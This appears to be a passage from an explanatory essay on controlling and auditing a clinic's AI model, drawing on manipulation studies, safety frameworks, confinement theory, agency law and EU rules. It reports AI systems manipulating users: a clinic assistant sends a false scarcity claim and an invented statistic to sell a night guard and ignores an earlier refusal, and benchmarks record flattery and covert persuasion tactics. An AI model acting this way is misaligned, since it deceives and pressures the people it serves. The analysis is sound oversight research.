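To:           patient 2217, mobile number on file
Exact text:   "With sedation for £180 you would barely
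              notice the injection. One slot left this week."
This run:     has read a health note about this patient
Free slots:   six this week
Alternative:  approved text, "We have set aside extra time"
If approved:  the harness sends it now and cannot recall it
```

The agent wrote the message, but the manager has to see it in full because the patient will read it. Everything else comes from the clinic's records, which also show that the claim about one remaining slot is false. The alternative follows *Access Control for Agentic AI*, which recommends that a prompt show both the consequence and a less intrusive option.

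Sometimes only the agent can give the reason for a request. It could choose one from a short list, and the harness could check that reason against the records where possible. If the manager wants a longer explanation, the harness should label it as the agent's account and show it after the facts. A good display does not guarantee a good decision, as Yan's experiment with plain descriptions shows, so the run rule should still refuse most of these requests without asking anyone.

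The Singapore Consensus of 2026 recommends that organisations set explicit points at which an agent must get new approval before acting outside its current scope. Permission given at deployment should not automatically cover a new need. The Consensus also cites guidance from Singapore's government that reserves human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users have set. At the clinic, contacting someone without a booking would need new approval, while sending an ordinary reminder would not.

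The Consensus also allows organisations to relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. A high approval rate would be poor evidence of reliability, because the manager may be approving requests without reading them or because the assistant argues well. Salerno and colleagues likewise advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Before giving the assistant a permanent grant to write to patients who have no booking, the clinic should review the messages the assistant has already sent and how many recipients complained or asked it to stop.

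## Auditing what an agent said and what it changed

An audit of the assistant's messages has to establish whether a grant covered each act, whether the message was acceptable, and whether it changed what patients did. Each question needs its own evidence, since a message can stay within every limit and still mislead people, and a misleading message may have no effect. An auditor can check the harness's records to see whether a grant covered an act. A person or another model has to read the message to judge whether it was acceptable. To learn whether it changed what patients did, the clinic has to compare patients who received it with similar patients who didn't.

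### A disputed message

Suppose the dental clinic still lets its assistant word its own mentions of paid treatments. One evening in October, a patient asks what a check-up costs. The assistant replies: "A check-up costs £60. Grinding can crack a tooth without warning, and our night guard is £180. Most patients wish they had bought one sooner." The patient buys the night guard. A week later the patient complains that the reply was frightening, and that the assistant had already taken no for an answer in March. The log contains this entry:

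```
entry:         88213
time:          14 October, 19:43
agent:         price-question agent (model v12, prompt v31)
action:        reply that mentions a treatment
grant:         mention treatments, patient 3046
given by:      clinic manager, 1 February
passed on by:  main assistant
recipient:     patient 3046, mobile number on file
data read:     price list
text sent:     (the full reply)
checks:        patient opened the conversation: yes
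               last mention: 2 March
               refusal on record: none
conversation:  5120
```

Most of these fields match those Microsoft recommends for agents: the agent's identity, its role and scope, the resource, the action, the person it acted for, the time, and an identifier that links the agent's decision to the system that carried it out. Microsoft warns that a log of the model's replies alone "looks present but is useless for forensics", because it leaves out the tool calls and authorisation decisions. In this case, such a log would show that the assistant mentioned a night guard, but not who had allowed it to.

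The harness has to write each log entry from its own records, and the agent should not have permission to edit the log. The log should also include refused calls, since a series of refusals shows what the agent was trying to do.

The grant allows one mention every six months, in a conversation the patient opened, and never after a refusal. The reply meets the first two conditions. But in March the patient had written "not for me, thanks", and the harness records a refusal only when someone presses a button. The assistant therefore broke the clinic's rule without exceeding the limits the software enforced. Because the entry lists each check and its result, instead of just "allowed", the reviewer can see which check failed, and the clinic can add a "no thanks" button to every mention.

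### Holding a delegator accountable

The main assistant passed this grant to a sub-agent under the harness's control, so the clinic can trace it. Outside the clinic's own software, nobody can stop a recipient from passing a grant on. In *OcapPub*, the proposal for contact by consent, Lemmer-Webber argues that designers should never claim to prevent what they can't. Designers make such a claim when they add a "do not delegate" flag. If Alice gives a tool only to Bob, he can still set up a proxy that forwards requests from a third person, Mallet, and Alice's tool will treat those requests as Bob's.

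Lemmer-Webber proposes holding Bob responsible for whatever happens through Bob's access, whether Bob or Mallet sent the request. Alice gives Bob a forwarder that logs every use as a use of the capability she gave Bob, and she can switch it off.

Suppose the clinic lets an outside booking service text patients, and the service secretly lets a marketing firm use that access to send advertisements. The clinic can't see the marketing firm, but if the advertisements come through the booking service's own reference, the clinic knows whom to hold responsible and can close that reference without cutting off its assistant. The clinic can do neither if the service and the assistant share a password, which is why Microsoft warns against shared secrets.

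Accountability also needs consequences outside the software. Lemmer-Webber gives the example of a therapist who could repeat what Alice says in private, but Alice could then sue, and the therapist could lose their licence. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so every chain of grants in the log should start with a person or company that is accountable for it. For the night guard, that person is the manager who gave the grant on 1 February.

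### Testing for manipulation

The log also helps an auditor check the reply's claims. It shows that the assistant had read only the price list, so the claim that most patients wish they had bought a night guard sooner has no source in the clinic's records. The sentence about cracked teeth is harder to judge, because it may be true and people could disagree about whether it is a fair warning or a scare.

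Researchers who test models for manipulation have to make this kind of judgement thousands of times, and they usually delegate most of it to another model. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 scenarios, mostly written with a model's help, in which someone seeks emotional support, advice on a purchase or similar help. GPT-4o played the user, with an assigned personality and weaknesses. Each of 13 models played the assistant for four turns, with a private instruction that stated its main objective. GPT-4o also scored 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, using both the assistant's replies and its private written reasoning.

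Four models averaged more than 30 points out of 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4, which is about as capable, scored lower, so greater capability doesn't necessarily mean more manipulation. Flattering feedback and covert tactics were common, but denying facts and doubling down on a falsehood never appeared in 13,000 dialogues. An auditor who looks only for blatant lies would miss most of the manipulation this test found. Invented facts and false claims of authority were rare, but they coincided with some of the largest drops in the simulated user's resistance, which is a reason to take the clinic's invented statistic seriously.

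The main weakness of such tests is that the user is simulated. Akbulut and colleagues, whose experiments with Gemini 3 Pro used real participants, also ran simulated conversations and found manipulative tactics more often in the simulated ones. Simulated tests are good for comparing models before choosing one, but the clinic can't use them to learn how its assistant behaves with its patients.

### Studies of real conversations

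That requires examining real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower someone by leading them to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values.

A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one on a scale from none to severe. To protect users' privacy, the researchers did not read the conversations. Software grouped similar ones and summarized each group.

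The most common severe problem, a potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of problem appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 percent of those about healthcare and wellness, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. The model usually put beliefs at risk by agreeing too readily with the user, and seldom by inventing something. A fact-checker that examined only the model's own claims would miss much of this risk.

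These figures measure the potential for harm, and evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018 percent, they appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the model had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

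They also studied more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Patient satisfaction scores would therefore be a poor substitute for reading what the clinic's assistant wrote.

### Agreement between human and machine judges

Results like these depend on whether the judging model applies its standard as a person would. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, tested this by asking people and a model whether a reply broke one stated rule. The studies measured agreement in different ways, so the figures are only roughly comparable:

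| Study | What the judges decided | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a reply broke one stated rule | 86.7% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severity, on four levels | 74.3% exact, 96.3% within one level |
| Akbulut and colleagues, clear cases | Whether a reply contained a given manipulative tactic | 94.8% |
| Akbulut and colleagues, hard cases | The same | 57.3% |

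In *EUDAIMONIA*, two people agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time, so the model agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with each other. The human labels in the study by Sharma and colleagues came from one person, who rated 50 conversations on seven scales, so we can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed.

On hard cases, part of the problem is that human raters disagree. Akbulut and colleagues gave a few of their hard cases to academic experts and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.046 with ordinary raters. When people disagree this much, a model has almost no consistent human standard to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested AI judges on descriptions of computer code, warns that merging several people's ratings into one label in such cases can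 make a model appear to equal or surpass human judges. The clinic should keep each reviewer's verdict and report the messages on which reviewers disagreed.

It should also ask narrow questions, such as whether the reply stated a fact that isn't on the treatment sheet, raised a danger the patient hadn't mentioned, or set a deadline. A model can screen for these, and a dentist can decide the doubtful cases. The invented statistic is enough to fail the night guard reply, so the clinic can uphold the complaint without deciding whether the sentence about cracked teeth was manipulative.

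### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

The companies that build the models also have standards, but these concern harm on a far larger scale. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its safety framework covers (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. Before releasing such a model publicly, the company would need a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

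The framework calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model, on the grounds that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the threshold and the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues as part of its work against manipulation. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

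In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its most serious risks. It would instead rely on its published rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader question for society and regulators, or as a matter for its usage rules.

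A capability threshold can stop a dangerous model before anyone misuses it. Rules of conduct can address smaller harms, but only if someone notices the conduct. Neither approach would detect a pushy message about a £180 night guard. The European Union's AI Act wouldn't necessarily cover it either, because, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, the Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The clinic therefore has to set its own standard and check the agent's messages against it.

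### Measuring whether a message changed anything

The patient who complained bought the night guard after reading the reply, but might have bought it anyway. Comparing patients whose replies mentioned night guards with patients whose replies didn't wouldn't show whether the mention led to purchases, because the assistant may mention night guards mostly to people who already worry about their teeth.

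A randomised comparison removes this problem. The software randomly sends each patient who asks about prices either the current reply or a plain one. The two groups then differ systematically only in the reply, so a difference in purchases that is too large to be luck must come from the wording. The clinic can compare its current reply with a milder one, but it shouldn't write a more frightening one to see what happens.

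The difficulty is the number of patients. Suppose 20 percent buy after the plain reply and 23 percent after the current one. The clinic accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when the wording makes no difference, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

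where $p_1$ is 0.20 and $p_2$ is 0.23. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. The result is about 2,940 patients per group, or 5,880 in total. The clinic has 4,000. The difference is squared in the formula, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients:

| Patients per group | Smallest rise from 20% that the trial can reliably detect |
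|---|---|
| 500 | 7.5 points |
| 2,000 | 3.7 points |
| 2,940 | 3.0 points |
| 20,000 | 1.1 points |

Even if every patient took part, the clinic could reliably detect only a rise of about 3.7 percentage points or more. It would need about 6,500 patients per group to detect a rise from 20 to 22 percent, the same size as the 2-in-100 rise in the earlier whitening example.

A small clinic can't conclude that its messages are harmless just because it finds no measurable effect. If 20 percent of patients bought in each group of 2,000, the true difference could still plausibly be as much as 2.5 percentage points, or 50 extra sales for every 2,000 patients. Waiting for statistical proof before removing an invented claim would be a mistake. The clinic has to rely mainly on the permissions it grants the agent and on reading the messages.

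The company that supplies the assistant can detect a smaller rise by pooling data from several clinics. Ten clinics of this size could provide 20,000 patients per group, enough to detect a rise of about 1.1 points. But the clinics should resemble one another, because effects can vary by country and subject. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model was also most effective at changing investment decisions and least effective with health supplements. A trial of financial advice in one country would therefore be weak evidence about dental patients in another.

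Some of these patients grind their teeth and need a night guard, so higher sales aren't necessarily harmful. The clinic should also count cancellations and have staff ask buyers a month later whether they would make the same choice. Even a very large trial measures only an average effect, so it can't show whether the reply swayed the patient who complained. The clinic can offer that patient a refund because the reply contained an unsupported claim, without proving that the claim caused the purchase.

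### The privacy cost of the log

A log that can settle such disputes also records what patients say about their fears, money and health. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, use audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but creates privacy risks. They advise looking for alternatives that reduce such a conflict and justifying any remaining trade-off.

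The clinic can reduce it considerably, because only one part of the audit needs the full conversation. A reviewer can check most grants using only times, counts and recipients. A randomised comparison needs only which version each patient received and whether they bought. The clinic can keep these records for years, store the conversation text separately, let fewer people read it and delete it sooner.

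Early deletion can remove evidence needed for a later complaint. If the clinic had erased all text after 90 days, the October reply would still have been there when the patient complained, but the "not for me, thanks" from March would have been gone. The software should therefore save any refusal in a separate field before it deletes the text, and a complaint should stop the deletion. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem when they studied changes over a year. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated. Signs of disempowerment increased in that sample, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from a change in who was leaving ratings.

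Sampling keeps strangers from reading most patients' messages, but it often misses rare problems. If severe cases made up 0.076 percent of the clinic's conversations, as they did of Claude's, a random sample of 200 would have only a 14 percent chance of including one. Reviewers could also read every conversation that led to a complaint or a cancelled purchase. They should count these separately, because conversations chosen for signs of a problem will make problems look more common than they are.

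An outside auditor makes it harder for the clinic to excuse its own sales messages, but also gives another party access to patients' conversations. To limit that access, the auditor could run a model inside the clinic's systems to judge the conversations and take away only the totals, much as Sharma and colleagues worked from summaries. This protects patients less at a small clinic, where a summary about a patient who fears needles and cancelled twice in May may describe only one person. The auditor should leave out any group below a minimum size and ask for the patient's permission before reading a full conversation.

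## Where influence differs from a permission

So far, the dental clinic has treated influence like file access, as something it can grant, limit and log. This works well for phone numbers and message counts but badly for wording. The problem with wording may be more than practical, because influence lacks several of the properties that make permissions controllable.

### Information that nobody can take back

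When the clinic revokes a reference to a patient's record, access to the record ends, but anyone who has already read there that the patient fears needles still knows it. The object-capability model never covered this knowledge, because Miller and Shapiro treat access to data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited".

They also say they do not propose to confine information given to "uncontrolled subjects", meaning programs that were already running and may have hidden connections. Alice can give such a program revocable access to something new. She can't impose a rule that removes what it already had, though she can set terms of entry, like a host who asks guests to leave their phones at the door. The clinic can set such terms for software it starts itself, but a receptionist already has memories and friends when hired and keeps them after leaving.

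Withdrawing an agent's permission also does not undo the influence it has already had on a person. Once a patient has read that grinding can crack a tooth without warning, withdrawing the assistant's permission to mention night guards does not remove the worry, and a correction only adds another message.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that computer secrets have the same problem. Nobody can take back a password that someone has already read, so designers control who reads it. On this view, information that can't be taken back calls for stricter limits before disclosure. The reply is convincing for memory, where the clinic can withhold a note from anyone who doesn't need it. It is less convincing for influence, because a patient who grinds their teeth needs to know about the risk, and the clinic can't tell the patient without causing some worry.

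### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) identified part of this gap in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. The paper describes a customer who gives private data to a program, called a service, that may secretly report to its owner. The aim is to stop the service from sending information to any program except its caller.

A service can leak data even when its access to files and messages is blocked. If it has a memory, it can store the data until its owner next calls it. It can encode data in the bill, since the owner receives a copy. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program can read the data from changes in speed. Lampson called this last path a covert channel, the kind of leak that Miller and Shapiro later set aside. The clinic could create a covert channel by accident. If the assistant always books extra time for patients who fear needles, anyone who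 can see the appointment diary can work out who they are.

Lampson proposed several rules for confinement:

- The service keeps nothing from one call to the next.
- Any program it calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts that program.
- The customer determines what goes into every remaining channel, for example by working out the bill from published prices.

Where this is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage and cap its rate, which resembles restricting an assistant to a few approved texts. But an agent with social powers breaks the rules almost by definition, because it has persistent memory and talks to people, whom the clinic can trust but can't confine.

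More importantly, confinement by design lets a program send information to its caller. It stops the program from leaking the caller's data to others, but persuasion happens in the answer the caller asked for. Miller and Shapiro's pocket calculator, for example, can't leak its buyer's finances, but its sums may still be wrong.

Lampson treated bad answers as a separate harm from leaks, with no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. Incorrect output is at least evidence of the problem, whereas a leak usually leaves none. Manipulation is harder to classify because the message survives in the log, but the damage is to someone's judgement, and a person who has been misled sees no reason to complain.

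### A key without a lock

Lemmer-Webber compares capabilities to car keys. The car's lock lets whoever has the key start the car, and it lets the owner lend a weaker key or, in principle, one that stops working on command.

Anyone who can reach a patient can try to persuade them, and doing so requires no token that the clinic could weaken or withdraw. A message is often persuasive because the reader trusts it, and the grounds for that trust can be faked. The harness can stop the assistant from signing as the dentist, but it can't reliably stop the assistant from inventing a claim about what most patients wish they had done, which gives the message false authority in much the same way.

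The effect also depends on the listener. A reference to a file gives access to the same file whoever uses it, but a sentence about cracked teeth may bore one patient and frighten another. Roeingh (2026) notes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that one AI companion design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Under European consumer law, the test is often how an average consumer would react. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, that test may not help when a system writes highly personalised messages to influence one individual.

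Least authority limits what a program can reach, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the program will do. The arrangement-only bound that Miller and Shapiro describe already assumes the worst about every program. A designer can do the same for persuasion by assuming that the assistant could talk any patient into anything. If the clinic's payment page accepts at most ten purchases a week that follow a conversation with the assistant, each of no more than £250, then those sales can cost patients at most £2,500 a week, or £130,000 a year, however persuasive the assistant is.

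This is a strength of the approach, and designers could use it more. It works only when the consequences pass through software that the clinic controls. A persuaded patient might also stop taking a medicine or fall out with a relative, and the clinic's software can't prevent either. To rule out such outcomes, a reviewer would have to predict the patient's response, which is no easier than predicting the receptionist's.

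### Tasks without an end

Least authority also depends on a defined task. The task of reminding someone about a visit clearly ends when the visit takes place. Friendship, care and teaching have no such clear end, and nobody can say in advance how much encouragement a pupil will need. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) makes a similar point about agents in general. A programmer can specify the exact goal of a chess program that perceives only the board and can only move pieces, but not that of an agent that acts in the world.

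Lemmer-Webber answers part of this. Many sandboxes, closed environments for running untrusted programs, require the user to choose every permission before the program starts. The user almost always allows too little at first, then keeps adding permissions until nearly everything is allowed. Capabilities can instead be granted "just in time", when they are needed. An open-ended relationship could then consist of many small, temporary grants. An AI tutor might receive one essay this week and a set of test results the next.

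Human agents also act without complete instructions. Desai and Riedl imagine a manager who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without saying how. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The choice was probably within the assistant's implied authority, which covers what an agent reasonably believes the principal (the person the agent acts for) has agreed to.

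Neither answer settles how much influence a relationship should allow. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them, promises always to be there, and encourages them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. Each message might pass a review, but after months of them the child may rely on the companion and turn to other people less.

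A harness could cap the hours a person spends with an agent, but someone who reaches the cap could be a teenager getting through a bad winter. Teaching is somewhat easier to limit, because a good tutor should become less necessary, so a designer could reduce the tutor's help as the pupil improves. A similar measure for friendship is hard to think of, because a friend who made contact only when a task required it would hardly be a friend.

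### Consent that influence can change

Agreement from the person being influenced may not supply the missing limit, because influence can affect the decision to agree to it. A key has no effect on its owner's decision to lend it. Suppose someone asks an AI companion for daily encouragement to exercise, and after a month the companion asks whether to continue. A "yes" may express what the person wants, or it may result from the month's messages.

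Desai and Riedl quote the *Restatement of Agency*, a standard summary of American agency law, which says that a principal's right of control presupposes the capacity to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. An AI agent could use influence to weaken a person's ability to assess it without interfering with their ability to shut it down.

Lemmer-Webber claims only that software should represent as much of consent as possible, not that any protocol can represent all of it. That is still worth doing for influence. The patient who asked for 30 days of help to stop smoking named the goal before the encouragement began, and the grant ends unless the patient renews it. The harness can make the renewal more independent of the agent's influence by asking the question itself, in fixed wording, after a few days without messages. This precaution will probably work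 least well for people who have come to depend on the agent, because the silence itself may make them say yes.

European law treats consent differently for different harms. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Consent can serve as the test here because making the image doesn't alter the person's judgement about whether to allow it. The Act's ban on manipulation does not list lack of consent as a condition. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that this ban also covers people who know that a system is using a manipulative technique but can't resist it.

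A parent would normally grant permissions on a child's behalf, but may not know there is anything to permit. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey of French families in which 40 percent of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly. Parents' estimates put the figure at 26 percent. Of the children that age who used such tools, 14 percent said they confided in them.

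### The danger of false assurance

Capability designers have a saying, "Only prohibit what you can prevent", which Lemmer-Webber revised into the rule against claiming to prevent what one can't. The revision lets a community forbid things that its software can't stop, and enforce the ban by other means, as long as nobody believes the software prevents them. For example, a messaging program can offer a "please keep this private" flag. The word "please" marks this as a request, which is important because someone who thinks the program prevents copying may reveal more than they otherwise would.

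A permission system for social powers could mislead people in the same way. Suppose the clinic's website says "Persuasion controls: on". The controls are real, since the assistant has no sales target and can offer treatments only in approved texts. But a patient might conclude that nothing the assistant writes could sway them unfairly, and read its answers less critically than they would read an advertisement. The manager might stop reading transcripts for the same reason. Desai and Riedl mention a related risk, that users can take false comfort simply because an agent provided an explanation.

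The clinic can answer this charge by changing the label and keeping the limits. An accurate notice would describe what the software does:

```
This assistant can text you at most twice about a visit.
It has no sales target.
Nobody checks the wording of its answers before you read them.
```

A marketing department would delete the last line, but it is the most useful one because patients can learn from it where they have to rely on their own judgement. Many won't read it, so an honest label doesn't remove the need for rules about what the assistant says and does to people.

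### Duties of loyalty

Agency law's duty of loyalty requires an agent to put the principal's interests ahead of its own. Desai and Riedl show why a spending limit can't replace this duty. A user tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450, and the agent pays $350 for a suitable model. Another shop sells the identical model for $300, so the user lost $50 even though the agent stayed within its authority. The agent may have preferred the more expensive shop because of values it acquired in training, or because the company behind the agent earns a commission there.

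One proposal is that engineers use agency law as a list of requirements, and add loyalty and disclosure to the usual training aims of being helpful, harmless and honest. Under this proposal, courts would not treat software as a legal agent. Doing so could help companies avoid responsibility, as Air Canada tried to do when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

Loyalty helps only the person the agent owes it to. Desai and Riedl discuss the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025, which rank the instructions of the business deploying a model above those of the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant declines to sell a competitor's product and offers to describe the shop's own. Legally, that assistant would be the shop's agent. The clinic's assistant likewise works for the clinic, and the patient is a third party, so a perfectly loyal assistant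 might push night guards harder. The duty would protect patients only if the clinic promised that its assistant acts for them, or if a law required the assistant to do so.

### Rules for relationships

Other proposals focus on the user's relationship with the agent, whoever the agent works for. In *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, Chesterman suggests six "relationship rules" for any system that simulates a personal relationship or invites dependency, however its maker markets it. Companies would have to identify when a system infers something sensitive, such as a user's emotional state, and meet higher standards for using it. They would also have to tell users whether the system is optimised for support or for retention and advertising. A table of granted permissions could easily miss that last distinction, because a companion designed to keep people talking may need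 no more permissions than a supportive one.

The European Union may soon make some of these ideas law. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems (*Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). According to Roeingh, AI companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.

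The memory rule is close to an ordinary grant, and a harness could enforce most of it. Its exception needs judgement, since a chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts overnight may lack context it needs the next day. The dependency rule concerns an effect, and Roeingh doubts that providers can predict where attachment turns into dependency. The proposal also does not expressly address training, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

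Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that the draft would make companies prove that their services are safe by design. A report requested by the Commission had recommended this shift in the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026). The shift seems sensible because the company, not the family, has the logs. But micro and small enterprises would not have to monitor their systems after release, which is when a slowly growing dependency would appear.

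### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the wording, which covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. A company can therefore break the law without intending to manipulate anyone. A grant of permission differs because it describes what an agent may do, not what happens to the person afterwards.

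However, the ban applies only under demanding conditions, which the Future of Privacy Forum sets out from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, including emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate.

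A companion ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The guidelines give as one example a therapeutic chatbot that influences people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. Whether the ban applies depends partly on the listener, and a grant can't express that kind of dependence.

The disputed £180 night guard would probably fall outside both bans, but scale, cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the people affected matter under the guidelines. A supplier whose software sent the same invented claim to a million people might therefore face a different assessment.

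### Proving a breach

All these rules reach conduct or effects that grants miss, but someone still has to prove a breach. Much of the proof would come from records that a permission system keeps:

| Rule | What someone would have to show | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | The agent passed over a better option for someone else's benefit | The options and prices it saw, its instructions, any commission |
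| KIDS Act proposal: memory | Information from an earlier chat entered a later one without a safety reason | What the harness put into each prompt, and why |
| KIDS Act proposal: dependency | The design was likely to make children dependent | Versions of the design, patterns of use over months, interviews with children |
| AI Act: manipulation | A banned technique distorted a decision and caused significant harm, or was likely to | The messages, the assigned goal and who set it, a comparison group, what the person lost |

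An agent's account of its motives is weak evidence. Desai and Riedl warn that a model's explanation may not match how it reached its choice, and they expect companies to need logs in case of litigation. In the phonograph case, a record that the agent had seen the $300 offer would be stronger evidence than any explanation. If the agent had no access to the commission rates and no instruction to favour a shop, the company could also use the agent's grants to show that a commission didn't affect that choice.

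Logs are less helpful for detecting dependency. They can show that a child talked to a companion every night for three months, but not whether the child stopped seeing friends because of it. Even this much logging conflicts with the memory rule, since a provider would have to keep a history of the child's use to notice the pattern. Under least authority, the provider can avoid the conflict by storing the dates and lengths of conversations where its safety staff can read them and giving the companion no reference to that store.
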